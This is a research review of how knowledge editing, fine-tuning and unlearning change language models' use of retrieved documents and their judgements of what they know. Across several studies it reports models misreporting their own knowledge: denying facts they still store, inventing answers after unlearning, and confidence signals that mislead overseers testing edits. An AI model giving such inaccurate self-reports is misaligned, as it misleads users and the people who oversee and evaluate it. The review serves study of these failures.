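Many deployed models answer using documents retrieved by a search system, which can contradict what the models learned in training. Unedited models vary widely in how often they follow the documents. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts two earlier studies. In one, where the researchers had only swapped a name in the passage, models kept the answer they had learned in training 47% of the time. In the other, where the passage was fluent text supporting a different answer, models followed the passage 96% of the time.

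Edited memories seem easy to override. In the multiple-choice study, Gu and colleagues also gave edited models passages that were irrelevant or that supported the old answer, the new answer or a third answer. Passages supporting the third answer readily suppressed the new answer. An overseer who tests an edit by showing the model a contrary document could conclude that the model had little confidence in the new fact, when any persuasive passage might have had the same effect.

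Editing can also change how a model weighs documents about facts that nobody edited. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on 174 facts about other subjects, all of which the original model knew well. For each fact, Anand compared the probabilities of the remembered answer and a rival answer after the model had read a passage:

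$$M(q,c) = \log P(\text{rival} \mid q, c) - \log P(\text{remembered} \mid q, c).$$

Here q is the question and c is the passage. The further M is from zero, the more strongly the model favours one answer. The passage could agree with the model's memory, report a genuine update, state a falsehood plainly, or state one with an unsupported claim to authority. A good model should accept the update and reject the falsehoods, and M should be furthest from zero when the model chooses correctly.

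A risk-coverage curve measures how well the size of the margin separates a model's right decisions from its wrong ones. Researchers rank the decisions from largest margin to smallest, then include them one at a time, recording the share included so far (the coverage) and the share of those that are wrong (the risk). The area under the curve is the average risk, so lower is better. Suppose a model makes four decisions and gets one wrong. If the wrong one has the smallest margin, the risk is 0, 0, 0 and then 1/4, which averages about 0.06. If it has the largest margin, the risk is 1, 1/2, 1/3 and then 1/4, which averages about 0.52. The model's accuracy is 75% in both cases, but in the second its confidence is a bad guide to which answers to trust.

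Anand measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. As a control, Anand added random low-rank noise, matched in size to the edits, to the same layers, then tried five noise strengths to see how much harm general damage would do.

| Change to the model | MMLU score | Spread of margins, relative to the original | Rise in area under the risk-coverage curve |
|---|---|---|---|
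| None | 62.75% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Noise of matched size | 62.50% | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| Cautious fine-tuning | 62.75% | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50% | 0.62 | 0.102 |
| Strongest noise | 37.25% | not reported | 0.088 |

The spread is for passages that plainly state a falsehood. The cautious fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, so MEMIT is the only surgical method in the table. Both raised the area about twenty times as much as the matched noise did. The error rate among the quarter of decisions with the widest margins rose from 21.7% to 34.2%, much more than the overall error rate did.

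Fine-tuning moved the typical margin towards memory, while MEMIT moved it towards the document. After both edits, margins varied less from one fact to another, so they were less useful for telling good decisions from bad. An ordinary calibration test would probably not have shown this. The expected calibration error rose from 0.296 to 0.299 after fine-tuning and to 0.311 after MEMIT, no more than the 0.313 for matched noise.

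The unchanged MMLU score is limited evidence against general damage. Every score Anand reports is a multiple of 0.25 points, which suggests a sample of 400 questions, and chance alone could move a score on a sample that size by two or three points. Fine-tuning also roughly tripled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. The strongest argument against general damage is therefore the noise test, in which noise that ruined the MMLU score raised the area by less than MEMIT did. Another control, which trained each edit towards some other edit's answer, destroyed the model at 1,000 edits, so it couldn't show whether the content of the edits matters.

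In a test with real retrieval, the model received a correct, an outdated and a deliberately misleading document for every question. Its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.4% after MEMIT and 47.1% after fine-tuning. Anand describes this as a stress test, since ordinary searches seldom return documents that conflict so much. After fine-tuning, the margins helped predict which questions the model would get wrong (AUROC 0.70), but after MEMIT they were close to chance (0.51). The effect also appeared in Mistral-7B after fine-tuning, though its size varied threefold with the order of the edits. AlphaEdit reduced Qwen's MMLU score to 27.5%, close to chance, so its results show little about how AlphaEdit affects the way a model weighs evidence. All of these results come from models with many edits, and a single edit, such as one about the Eiffel Tower, may not have the same effects.

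### Editing the confidence itself

Ordinary editing methods push one answer's probability as high as they can. SoftEdit, the method in *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (Qiu, Hakso and colleagues, 2026), lets the researcher choose how to divide the probability among several answers. It is for questions with no single right answer, such as what people do before going to bed. If 60% of those surveyed said they brush their teeth and 40% said they read, the edited model should give those answers in the same proportions.

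SoftEdit changes the last matrix in the model, which turns activations into scores for each token. It changes only the rows for tokens that appear in the chosen answers. The training brings the probabilities of the answers' first tokens close to the target and teaches the model to complete each answer correctly. For related questions, one additional training term makes the probabilities of plausible answers change together as the wording varies. Another uses prompts that state a single answer outright, so that the model learns when to stop dividing the probability. SoftEdit stores each change separately and applies it only when a new question closely resembles the edited one.

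Qiu and colleagues scored how closely the model's probabilities matched the survey, with 1 as a perfect match. On questions that Llama-3.1-8B originally got wrong, SoftEdit raised the average score from 0.04 to 0.95. It scored 0.72 on reworded versions of those questions, but only 0.47 on related questions where people's answers were distributed differently. AlphaEdit, adapted to use the same targets, scored 0.38 on the edited questions.

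An edit can therefore set a model's answer probabilities quite precisely, at least with a method designed for this. But the target probabilities come from a survey of people, and the model can match them without assessing how reliable its own answers are.

SoftEdit also does not train the model to state its confidence. Hase and colleagues explain that adding a statement of confidence to the edit would not be enough. If an editor trains a model to answer "Rome, I am 80% sure of it" every time, the probability of "Rome" goes to 100%, so the model will say it is 80% sure of an answer it always gives.

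## When its knowledge changes, does the model's sense of what it knows change too?

Before it answers a question, a model can judge whether it will get the answer right. Developers use this judgement to decide when a system should answer, search for documents or pass the question to a stronger model. If an edit changes what the model knows but not this judgement, the model will decline questions it has learned to answer or guess at ones it can no longer answer. The edit that relocates the Eiffel Tower is a poor test of either problem because it replaces one answer with another. The informative experiments change whether the model has the right answer at all.

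### Early work on predicting right answers

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed that models could learn to make this judgement. They sampled answers to each question from Anthropic's models of up to 52 billion weights and recorded the share that were right. They then gave the model an extra output, read at the last token of the question, and trained it to predict that share. They called the share P(IK), the probability that "I know".

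After training on trivia, the model's P(IK) predictions also helped identify which maths, coding and story-completion questions it could answer, though the probabilities were poorly calibrated on these tasks. P(IK) rose when the researchers supplied a relevant document or a useful hint for a maths problem, so it depended on the context as well as the question.

The predictor might still have learned only which questions are hard in general. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of about equal ability trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. This is a little evidence of self-knowledge, but it doesn't show whether a predictor fitted to one model stays accurate when that model's knowledge changes.

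### Features that mark a name as known

Later researchers looked for the source of the judgement in the activations. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set:

$$x \approx \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j + b.$$

Here x is the activation vector, each d_j is a direction, a_j(x) is its strength (zero for most directions) and b is a constant. Researchers often call these directions features because many correspond to a recognisable concept.

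The team asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They looked for features that were active on one group but not the other. The features that best separated the groups were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. In the 2-billion-weight model, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

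To test whether the model used these features, the researchers added a multiple of one feature's direction to the activations at the name and at the tokens that end the user's message. They used the chat version of the model, which its developers had trained to decline some questions it can't answer. Strengthening the "unknown" feature raised refusals to almost 100% on a set of 100 questions about unknown names and made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature lowered refusals slightly and led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The changes were large, about twice the size of the activations, and they had less effect in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

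In one version of the experiment, the researchers edited the weights, removing the "unknown" direction from every matrix that could write it. The model then refused far less often, although they had given it no new facts. A change to the weights can therefore make a model more likely to answer without adding to its knowledge. This is the reverse of an edit that adds a fact without changing how likely the model is to answer.

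The features had much less influence on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When asked "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, the unaltered model tended towards "yes" even for names it didn't know. Strengthening either feature shifted the balance between "yes" and "no" in the expected direction, but only slightly for unknown names. Ferrando and colleagues also found that the "unknown" feature reduced how strongly later parts of the model attended to the name when retrieving facts about it. The feature therefore affects recall itself, and may also be a basis for the model's reports about what it can recall.

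Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of features, active by default, pushes the model to say it lacks the information. A "known entity" feature switches that group off when the question is about somebody familiar, such as Michael Jordan. The model declined to answer a question about an unknown "Michael Batkin", but when the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, it said quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. The model can also make up an answer without this intervention if it recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, because recognition can still switch off the refusal.

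### What this predicts for a surgical edit

Neither study edited facts, so the following is an inference. These features respond mainly to a name, whereas an edit usually changes one fact about the thing it names. Editing the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome doesn't make the name less familiar, so the "known" signal should survive and the model should still judge that it can answer. That judgment would be correct, but only because the edit left the model with an answer.

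A harder case is an edit that adds a fact about somebody obscure. Suppose researchers use ROME to teach a model that Michael Batkin plays tennis. If the "unknown" signal stays on, the model may decline to answer even though its weights now favour "tennis". But ROME makes its change in the middle layers at the last token of the name, where Ferrando's team found the recognition features. The vector it adds could make "tennis" more likely and also weaken the "unknown" signal. The model might then treat Batkin as generally familiar and invent a birthplace for him. Researchers could tell these outcomes apart by asking the edited model about his sport and his birthplace, and recording the recognition features each time.

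### A judgement that forms after the fact

*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* examines what happens to the judgement when a model's knowledge changes, mostly through fine-tuning. The researchers ask the model, "Can you answer this question correctly?" and compute a score from the probabilities of the two possible replies:

$$J(q) = \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid q)}{P(\text{yes} \mid q) + P(\text{no} \mid q)}.$$

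They use AUROC to measure how well J predicts whether the model then answers question q correctly. They also split J at 0.5 into "yes" and "no", and call the errors illusions (a "yes" before a wrong answer) and omissions (a "no" before a right answer).

The team looked for where the judgement arises by adapting the causal tracing that Meng and colleagues had used for facts, recording when the original "yes" or "no" returned. In Qwen2.5-7B the effect peaked at layer 20 or 21 of 28, about two-thirds of the way through the network, under each of six wordings of the question. Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion weights showed the same pattern. The ROME tracing had located facts about a third of the way through.

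The gap between the two depths is weaker evidence than it seems for a separation between recall and judgement. The late effect came mostly from the prompt's final tokens, while the question's tokens mattered most in the early and middle layers. Any reply has to pass through those final tokens, so tracing could produce a late peak even if "yes" came straight from recalling the answer. The late signal also appeared when the judgement was wrong. Fine-tuning provides better evidence for some separation. Training Qwen2.5-7B on facts changed its early and middle layers most, while training it on judgements changed its late layers most.

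### Training on facts upsets the judgement

The main comparison covers seven models. The team fine-tuned each model on trivia questions and answers, then tested its answers and judgements on questions it had not trained on. In a further run, they added training on judgements after the training on facts. The table gives the results.

| Model | Accuracy, before and after training on facts | AUROC before | AUROC after training on facts | AUROC after further training on judgements |
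|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39% → 51% | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% → 60% | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66% → 72% | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% → 72% | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% → 76% | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.735 |

Accuracy rose in all seven models, and AUROC fell in all but the 14B model. The drop was large only in the 3B model. In the two smallest models, AUROC had little room to fall because their judgements were close to guessing from the start.

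AUROC can fall when a model's knowledge changes but its judgement of what it knows stays the same. Suppose a model puts its chances of answering four questions correctly at 90%, 80%, 40% and 20%, and gets only the first two right. Its AUROC is 1.0. If it then learns the answer to the fourth question but still rates its chances at 20%, it ranks only two of the three questions it can answer above the one it can't, and its AUROC drops to 0.67.

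The published error rates imply that Qwen2.5-7B answered "yes" to about 66% of questions before the training and 51% afterwards, although it could answer more of them correctly after training. The 14B and 32B models answered "yes" more often as their accuracy rose. So the models' judgement of what they knew did change, but in the 7B model it changed in the wrong direction. Because these questions were outside the training set, much of that change looks like a side effect on the judgement in general, not a failure to register particular new facts.

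A second experiment tested the taught facts themselves. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B harder, with five passes through 5,000 questions. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 68.0% to 87.4%, but the AUROC of its judgements fell from 0.702 to 0.458, slightly worse than guessing. Almost all of its judgements were now that it could answer the question. Other signals of confidence did little better, with an AUROC of 0.590 for the probability of the model's answer and 0.54 to 0.55 for measures based on agreement between repeated answers.

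This training also lowered accuracy on new questions from 67.2% to 54.6%. AUROC on new questions fell from 0.688 to 0.519 in the main run, but averaged 0.627 across three repeat runs with larger batches.

### Facts that no model could have known

Trivia has a drawback for this purpose, because a model may have met similar questions, or even questions about whether it knows the answer, in its original training. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, avoided this with questions about invented events. They measured self-knowledge with a statistic from psychology:

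$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false alarm rate}).$$

The hit rate is how often the model says "yes, I know" to questions it answers correctly, and the false alarm rate is how often it says so to questions it gets wrong. The function Φ⁻¹ converts each rate into a position on a bell curve. A model with a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 50% scores about 1.0, while a model that says "yes" equally often for both kinds of question scores 0.

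A model that knows most of the answers can seem to recognize what it knows just by claiming to know nearly everything, and d′ corrects for this. On ordinary trivia, Gemini 3 Flash claimed to know 96% of the answers and got 93% right, so its claims usually matched its performance. But its d′ was only 0.68, and when it said it didn't know, it still answered correctly 77% of the time. GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each had a d′ of about 0.95.

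The experiment on new knowledge used the much smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B. Fine-tuning on half of the invented questions raised its accuracy from 1.45% to 51.64%, but d′ barely changed, from 0.23 to 0.20. The published scores imply that the model claimed to know the answers to about 23% of the questions before fine-tuning and roughly half afterwards. This increase was broadly in line with its gain in accuracy, but the model could not tell which answers it had learned.

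Park and colleagues then trained the model to judge its own knowledge, using only ordinary trivia. Their method makes many slightly altered copies of the model, scores each copy on its answers and judgements together, and moves the weights towards the copies that scored best. The model's d′ on the invented facts rose to 0.65. They take this as evidence that the model had learned to consult its internal state, since its training had included no judgements about those facts.

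The other results from the same test weaken that reading. The model answered 51.09% of the questions correctly, and its judgements matched its performance 48.97% of the time. A model that always said "no" would have matched 48.91% of the time. The improved d′ therefore seems to come from very few "yes" answers, and for practical purposes the model denied knowing facts that it could state.

### A direct test with MEMIT

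One experiment in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* used MEMIT to edit 200 facts from the zsRE dataset in a single batch, then measured answers and judgements on those facts and on 1,000 unrelated trivia questions.

| Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 edited facts | 3.5% | 64.0% | 0.594 | 0.553 |
| 1,000 unrelated questions | 63.3% | 62.7% | 0.726 | 0.709 |

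The researchers conclude that surgical editing also makes the model's judgements about what it knows match its actual knowledge less well. The fall in AUROC from 0.594 to 0.553 is weak support. An accuracy of 3.5% on 200 facts means only seven right answers, and an AUROC based on seven positive cases could easily be off by 0.1.

The figure after the edit is more informative. The model now answered 128 of the edited questions correctly and 72 incorrectly, but its judgement separated the two groups little better than chance. It still judged unrelated questions fairly well. This fits the idea that a targeted edit adds answers without updating the model's judgement about them, whereas the harder fine-tuning spoiled its judgement on unrelated questions too.

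The test does not show whether the model's judgement followed the edit, because AUROC only compares the edited facts with one another. It would stay low even if the model said "no" to all 200 before the edit and "yes" to all 200 after, which would be a large and mostly justified change. To detect such a change, researchers would have to report how often the model said "yes" to the edited questions before and after the edit, and the same figures for obscure facts they had not edited.

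### Giving the judgement its own training

The remedy in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* puts knowledge and judgement into separate sets of added weights and trains them in three stages.

In the first stage, the model learns new facts from corrected versions of its own answers. When asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, it might respond that the book is a nineteenth-century novel, probably by Charlotte Brontë. The researchers replace only the wrong name with "Jane Austen" and train only on the replacement. This disturbs the rest of the model less than training on bare questions and answers. They also save copies of the model at several points during training.

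The second stage uses those copies. For each one, the researchers record which questions it gets right. They then train a single set of judgement weights, φ, to predict the result for every copy:

$$\mathcal{L}(\varphi) = -\frac{1}{|Q|\,(T+1)} \sum_{q \in Q} \sum_{t=0}^{T} \log P_{\kappa_t,\varphi}\big(Y_t(q) \mid q\big).$$

Here Q is the set of questions, κ_t is the knowledge in copy t, and Y_t(q) is "yes" if that copy answers q correctly and "no" otherwise. An early copy might get the Austen question wrong while a later copy gets it right. The correct judgement then changes while the question stays the same, so to succeed, φ has to use something that differs between the copies rather than memorise which questions are hard.

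The third stage rewards the model for reasoning briefly, judging whether it can answer, and then either answering or explaining why it can't. The model earns 2 points if it correctly says it can answer and then gives the right answer. It loses 2 if it says it can answer a question beyond its knowledge and gets it wrong, and loses 1 if it declines a question it could have answered.

On 1,000 questions outside the training set, Qwen2.5-7B progressed as follows.

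| Stage | Accuracy | AUROC | Said "yes" when wrong | Said "no" when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.2% | 0.688 | 68.3% | 12.2% |
| New facts | 67.9% | 0.603 | 60.1% | 28.3% |
| Judgement added | 69.9% | 0.770 | 47.8% | 18.7% |
| Rewarded for judging and answering | 69.2% | 0.809 | 43.2% | 18.4% |

Even the gentler training on facts lowered AUROC, although it did not reduce accuracy. The second stage then raised AUROC above its original level. On the questions the model had been taught, AUROC fell from 0.702 to 0.575 and then rose to 0.803, so the model's judgement of what it knew had adapted to the new facts themselves.

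The result is more a repair than an improvement. EliCal, an existing method of training models to state their confidence, reached 0.810 on the original model without any new facts, though it lowered accuracy to 62.2%. The fully trained model still said "yes" to 43.2% of the questions it then got wrong.

A test with three rounds of new facts shows most clearly that a judgement can go out of date. The team trained one set of judgement weights after the first round and froze it, and retrained another set after every round. The frozen judgement's AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.754, and its rate of illusions rose from 45.5% to 75.2%. The retrained judgement's AUROC stayed near 0.80, and its rate of illusions fell to 19.5%. The frozen version still ranked questions fairly well but said "yes" far too often, so a developer who checked only the ranking would have missed most of the problem.

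The team did not try the remedy on the MEMIT model. A MEMIT edit doesn't produce a series of half-trained copies, but researchers could create one by applying 200 edits in batches of 20 and saving the model after each batch. It is unknown whether the resulting judgement would work for the next edit without further training. The remedy may also fail on some models, since direct training on judgements left two Llama 2 models at exactly 0.5.

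### What the trained judgement responds to

Several checks by the same team give reason to doubt that the trained judgement draws on the stored fact. On 1,149 questions, the model got all 16 sampled answers wrong. It should have rated its chances as low on all of them. But its average score was 0.413 when the wrong answers varied widely and 0.808 when they nearly all agreed, so on average it rated its consistent errors as likely to be right. Only 31 questions were in the second group, though.

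In another check, the researchers put a short text before each question, excluding texts that contained the answer. With no text, the average score was 0.599 and accuracy was 40.8%. Adding a few unrelated words lowered the score to 0.184, although accuracy rose slightly. Adding false sentences on the question's topic raised the score to 0.772, while accuracy fell to 39.7%.

The psychologist Asher Koriat proposed in 1993 that people infer a feeling of knowing from whatever comes to mind, without inspecting the memory itself. The model's behaviour resembles this, but the researchers don't claim that it uses the same process. They also didn't run these checks on the original model, so the training may have created the sensitivity. If a surgically edited model judges in the same way, its judgement of whether it knows where the Eiffel Tower is will depend on how much tower-related material the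 question brings up and how consistently it answers "Rome". An edit that works every time could then produce a stronger feeling of knowing than one that leaves the model's answers varying between Rome and Paris.

A model may judge what it knows more accurately if it writes out some reasoning first. On 440 maths problems, the trained judgement had an AUROC of 0.60 when the model saw only the question and 0.91 when it saw its complete solution. With the complete solution, though, the model is assessing an answer rather than predicting whether it can find one.

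### Acting on confidence without reporting it

All of these tests ask the model whether it knows, and its training text is full of people answering such questions. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) instead tests the model's choices, a method adapted from research on animals, which can't describe their uncertainty but can decline a difficult trial. In the Delegate Game, a model first sees how a teammate did on a set of questions. It then either answers each new question from the same set or hands it to the teammate, aiming for the pair to get as many right as possible. A model with a usable sense of its own knowledge should keep the questions it can answer and pass on the rest.

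Ackerman tested 17 models released in 2024 and 2025 on difficult science questions and obscure facts. An earlier, ordinary test had shown which of the questions each model could answer. To rule out simple cues, Ackerman controlled for topic, question length and, for the science questions, human-rated difficulty. For some models, the analysis also controlled for the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

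The remaining link between knowing the answer and keeping the question rather than delegating it was weak, with a correlation of at most 0.3. Using the spread of the model's answer probabilities instead of whether its answer was correct raised the best correlation to nearly 0.5. Newer models generally did better. Most of them therefore had some internal signal they could act on, but they often relied as much or more on how hard a question looked. Several delegated questions with numerical answers more often than other questions, even though they were better than average at them.

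Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the pair to outscore its better member working alone, by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones. Some models rarely delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record. Ackerman attributes this reluctance to their later training, so a poor score can reflect a habit of answering as well as a lack of self-knowledge.

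A companion experiment, the Second Chance Game, tests whether a model can anticipate which answer it would give. The model sees a question again, is told that its earlier answer was wrong, and has to choose a different one without being shown the earlier answer. In control trials, it is told only that its answer was lost in transmission. Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but at best about half as often as they should have. Ackerman could rule out simpler strategies, such as answering more randomly, on both sets of multiple-choice questions for only three models, all from OpenAI.

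Both games could be used on edited models, and neither depends on what a model has learned to say about itself. For the Delegate Game, researchers could use MEMIT to teach a model 200 obscure facts and see whether it stops delegating questions about them while still delegating similar questions about facts they didn't edit. In the Second Chance Game, a model that now places the Eiffel Tower in Rome should move away from Rome when told that its earlier answer was wrong. If it moved away from Paris instead, its sense of what it would say would still reflect the model before the edit. The comparison would need many questions and a version with neutral wording, because even unedited models in the Delegate Game changed their earlier answers on nearly 30% of the questions they kept.

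## After unlearning, does the model know that it no longer knows?

When engineers erase a fact without putting another in its place, the model should stop claiming to know it.

After unlearning, a model can misreport its knowledge in two ways. It can deny knowing something it still knows (false ignorance), or it can lose the knowledge and invent an answer instead of admitting it doesn't know (unacknowledged ignorance). The experiments below all used unlearning, which usually changes the weights more widely than a localized edit and often aims to remove all knowledge of a person or field.

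### What would a model say if it had never learned the fact?

The traditional ideal is a model trained from scratch on everything except the data to be forgotten. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should reserve the word "unlearning" for attempts to reach it. If D is the training data, F the part to forget and Θ′ the unlearned model, exact unlearning requires

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_{D \setminus F}),$$

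where ℒ is the distribution of models that the procedure can produce, since training involves chance. Approximate unlearning allows a small difference between the two sides.

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, define the ideal unlearned model as one that is as unsure of the fact as a model trained without it. They measure uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p(y) log p(y), which is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when every answer is equally likely. They also treat refusal as a sign of unlearning, reasoning that a modern instruction-trained model that doesn't hallucinate will decline a question it can't answer.

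But real models do hallucinate. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that nobody can predict what the retrained model would say, and that it might well make something up. A person who asked for their data to be deleted could then get a confident false answer about themselves and be unable to tell whether the unlearning had caused it. The retrained model can also give partly right answers, as Yoon and colleagues note, and a model that always refuses may differ from it more than one that sometimes answers.

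The ideal therefore specifies how uncertain the model should be, but not whether it should admit the uncertainty. It would be fairer to compare the unlearned model's self-reports with the original model's reports about similar facts that the original never knew. For example, if the original model admits ignorance about 30% of obscure towers, an unlearned model that admits ignorance about the Eiffel Tower 30% of the time is no less candid than the original.

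### Three families of method

Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, sort the main unlearning methods into three families. All of them minimise a loss of the same general form:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\big[\mathcal{L}_f(x,y;\theta)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_R}\big[\mathcal{L}_r(x,y;\theta)\big].$$

The first term trains the model to forget the forget set D_F. The second preserves the model's behaviour on other data, D_R, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The families differ in the forgetting term.

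**Refusal training** pairs each question in the forget set with a reply such as "I don't know" and trains the model to give that reply. The loss is −log π(refusal | x), where π(refusal | x) is the probability the model assigns to the refusal given question x. This term does not act on the stored answer, so one would expect false ignorance, in which the model says it doesn't know an answer it still stores.

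**Feature scrambling** disrupts the model's activations on the forget set. The best-known method, RMU, pushes the activation M at each token towards a fixed random vector u, scaled by c, by minimising ‖M − cu‖². A related method, ME+GD, makes the model's predictions as spread out as possible. These methods target the knowledge but don't train the model to say that it is gone, so one would expect the model not to acknowledge its ignorance.

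**Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training and lowers the probability of the original answer. A gentler variant, negative preference optimisation (NPO), compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, π₀:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1+\rho^{\beta})\big].$$

Here ρ is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability, and β controls how sharply the loss responds to that ratio. Both versions train the model to stop giving the answer without specifying what it should say instead, so we can predict very little about its self-reports from them.

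### Refusing once, and refusing again

Gu and colleagues evaluated nine methods from these families, mainly on Zephyr-7B, a chat model with 7 billion weights. The methods were meant to remove the hazardous biology knowledge covered by WMDP, a benchmark for removing knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The original model got 64.7% of the multiple-choice questions right, while guessing would get 25%.

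The team then asked roughly 1,200 of the questions without answer options and counted how often the model declined to answer or said it didn't know. When it did, they asked, "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" and required a yes or no. They counted the refusal as stable if the model said "yes" or refused again. The table includes ReVa, their own remedy.

| Model | Refused the first time | Refused and held to it |
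|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| BLUR (a refinement of RMU) | 8.8% | 6.6% |
| ME+GD | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

RMU is a clear case of a model losing knowledge without acknowledging it. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a separate study with the same model and benchmark, reports that RMU cut accuracy on the biology questions from 64% to 29%, close to guessing. Yet the RMU model in the table refused no more often than the original. Asked about Vioxx, a painkiller whose maker withdrew it because of heart risks, it made up a description of the drug. Models unlearned with scrambling and gradient-ascent methods also had low refusal rates when told to refuse if they didn't know or weren't confident.

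Refusal training produced the opposite error. In a second model, with 8 billion weights, it raised the refusal rate from 5.9% to 15.0% but barely changed multiple-choice accuracy, which went from 71.1% to 70.7%. The trained model maintained only 35% of its refusals when asked the second question, whereas the original model maintained 94% of its few refusals.

Combining RMU, which removes the knowledge, with refusal training, which teaches the model to say it doesn't know, didn't solve the problem. The combined model refused 63.4% of the questions but held to only about four in ten of those refusals. Gu and colleagues conclude that refusal training links certain question wordings to a stock phrase and doesn't give the model real self-knowledge.

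The refusal training and scoring complicate this conclusion because both mixed withholding an answer with claiming ignorance. The stock replies included "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism", which declines to answer but doesn't claim ignorance. The program that counted refusals matched phrases such as "unable to answer" as well as "I don't know". A model that was withholding an answer would be right to say "no" when asked whether it was sure it didn't know, but the scoring would treat that as backing down. Some of the false ignorance may therefore be open refusal, and some of the instability may come from the follow-up question.

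### Picking "I don't know" from a list

Gu and colleagues also added a fifth option, "I don't know", to the multiple-choice questions. Models unlearned by gradient ascent often chose it. On the 8-billion-weight model, NPO raised the rate from 12.1% to 71.0%, which could look like self-knowledge.

To check, the researchers replaced the text of the fifth option with an irrelevant sentence, such as "I like the weather in California." The NPO model still chose it 71.1% of the time. The model trained with SimNPO, a related method, chose the fifth option 57.2% of the time with either text. The models had developed a preference for the last position, regardless of the text there.

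When the researchers moved the extra option to a random position, the preference disappeared.

| Model | Chose "I don't know" | Chose the irrelevant sentence | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.9% | 3.7% | 6.2 |
| Refusal training | 22.4% | 19.6% | 2.8 |
| RMU | 18.3% | 15.5% | 2.8 |
| NPO | 19.2% | 17.7% | 1.6 |
| SimNPO | 20.8% | 19.9% | 0.9 |

With five options, random choice gives 20%. The difference between the columns measures how much the meaning of "I don't know" affects the choice. It was largest in the original model, even though the unlearned models had more reason to choose that option.

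General damage explains part of this. The NPO version of Zephyr got 53 questions right on a general-knowledge test where the original got 1,591, and it followed none of the test instructions. The researchers found that gradient-ascent models put nearly all their probability on a few first tokens, which were often irrelevant. They argue that the losses in this family can grow without limit as the answer's probability approaches zero, so training has no natural end. That is true of plain gradient ascent, but the NPO loss shown above approaches zero as the answer's probability falls, so NPO's failure needs another explanation.

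### Where the probability goes

One possibility is that the probability taken from the answer must move to other responses, and neither loss determines which ones. Li and colleagues studied this with TOFU, a dataset of questions about invented authors that researchers first teach to a model and then remove. One question was which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes in. The original model replied that she typically writes in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, the probability of that sentence fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model replied, "She mainly writes in English."

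When unlearning makes a model's usual sentence less likely, the lost probability tends to move to responses that were already likely, which the researchers call the squeezing effect. Suppose a model gives its usual sentence a probability of 80%, a paraphrase 15% and everything else 5%. If unlearning cuts the usual sentence to 10% and the rest keep their proportions, the paraphrase rises to 67.5%. For a fact the model knows well, the next most likely response is usually the same fact in other words and seldom an admission of ignorance.

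To see whether this was typical, Li and colleagues sampled many answers from the original model, sorted them by probability, and had another language model rate how close each was in meaning to the answer being erased. The most probable answers were the closest in meaning. Answers from the NPO model were nearly as close, and much closer than answers from a model retrained without the data. During NPO training, probability moved to the likely paraphrases and stayed there. Plain gradient ascent also moved probability there at first, but then damaged the model's language altogether.

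Such a model still knows the answer, so saying that it doesn't would be wrong. But a test that only compares the model's wording with the original answer would count the fact as forgotten.

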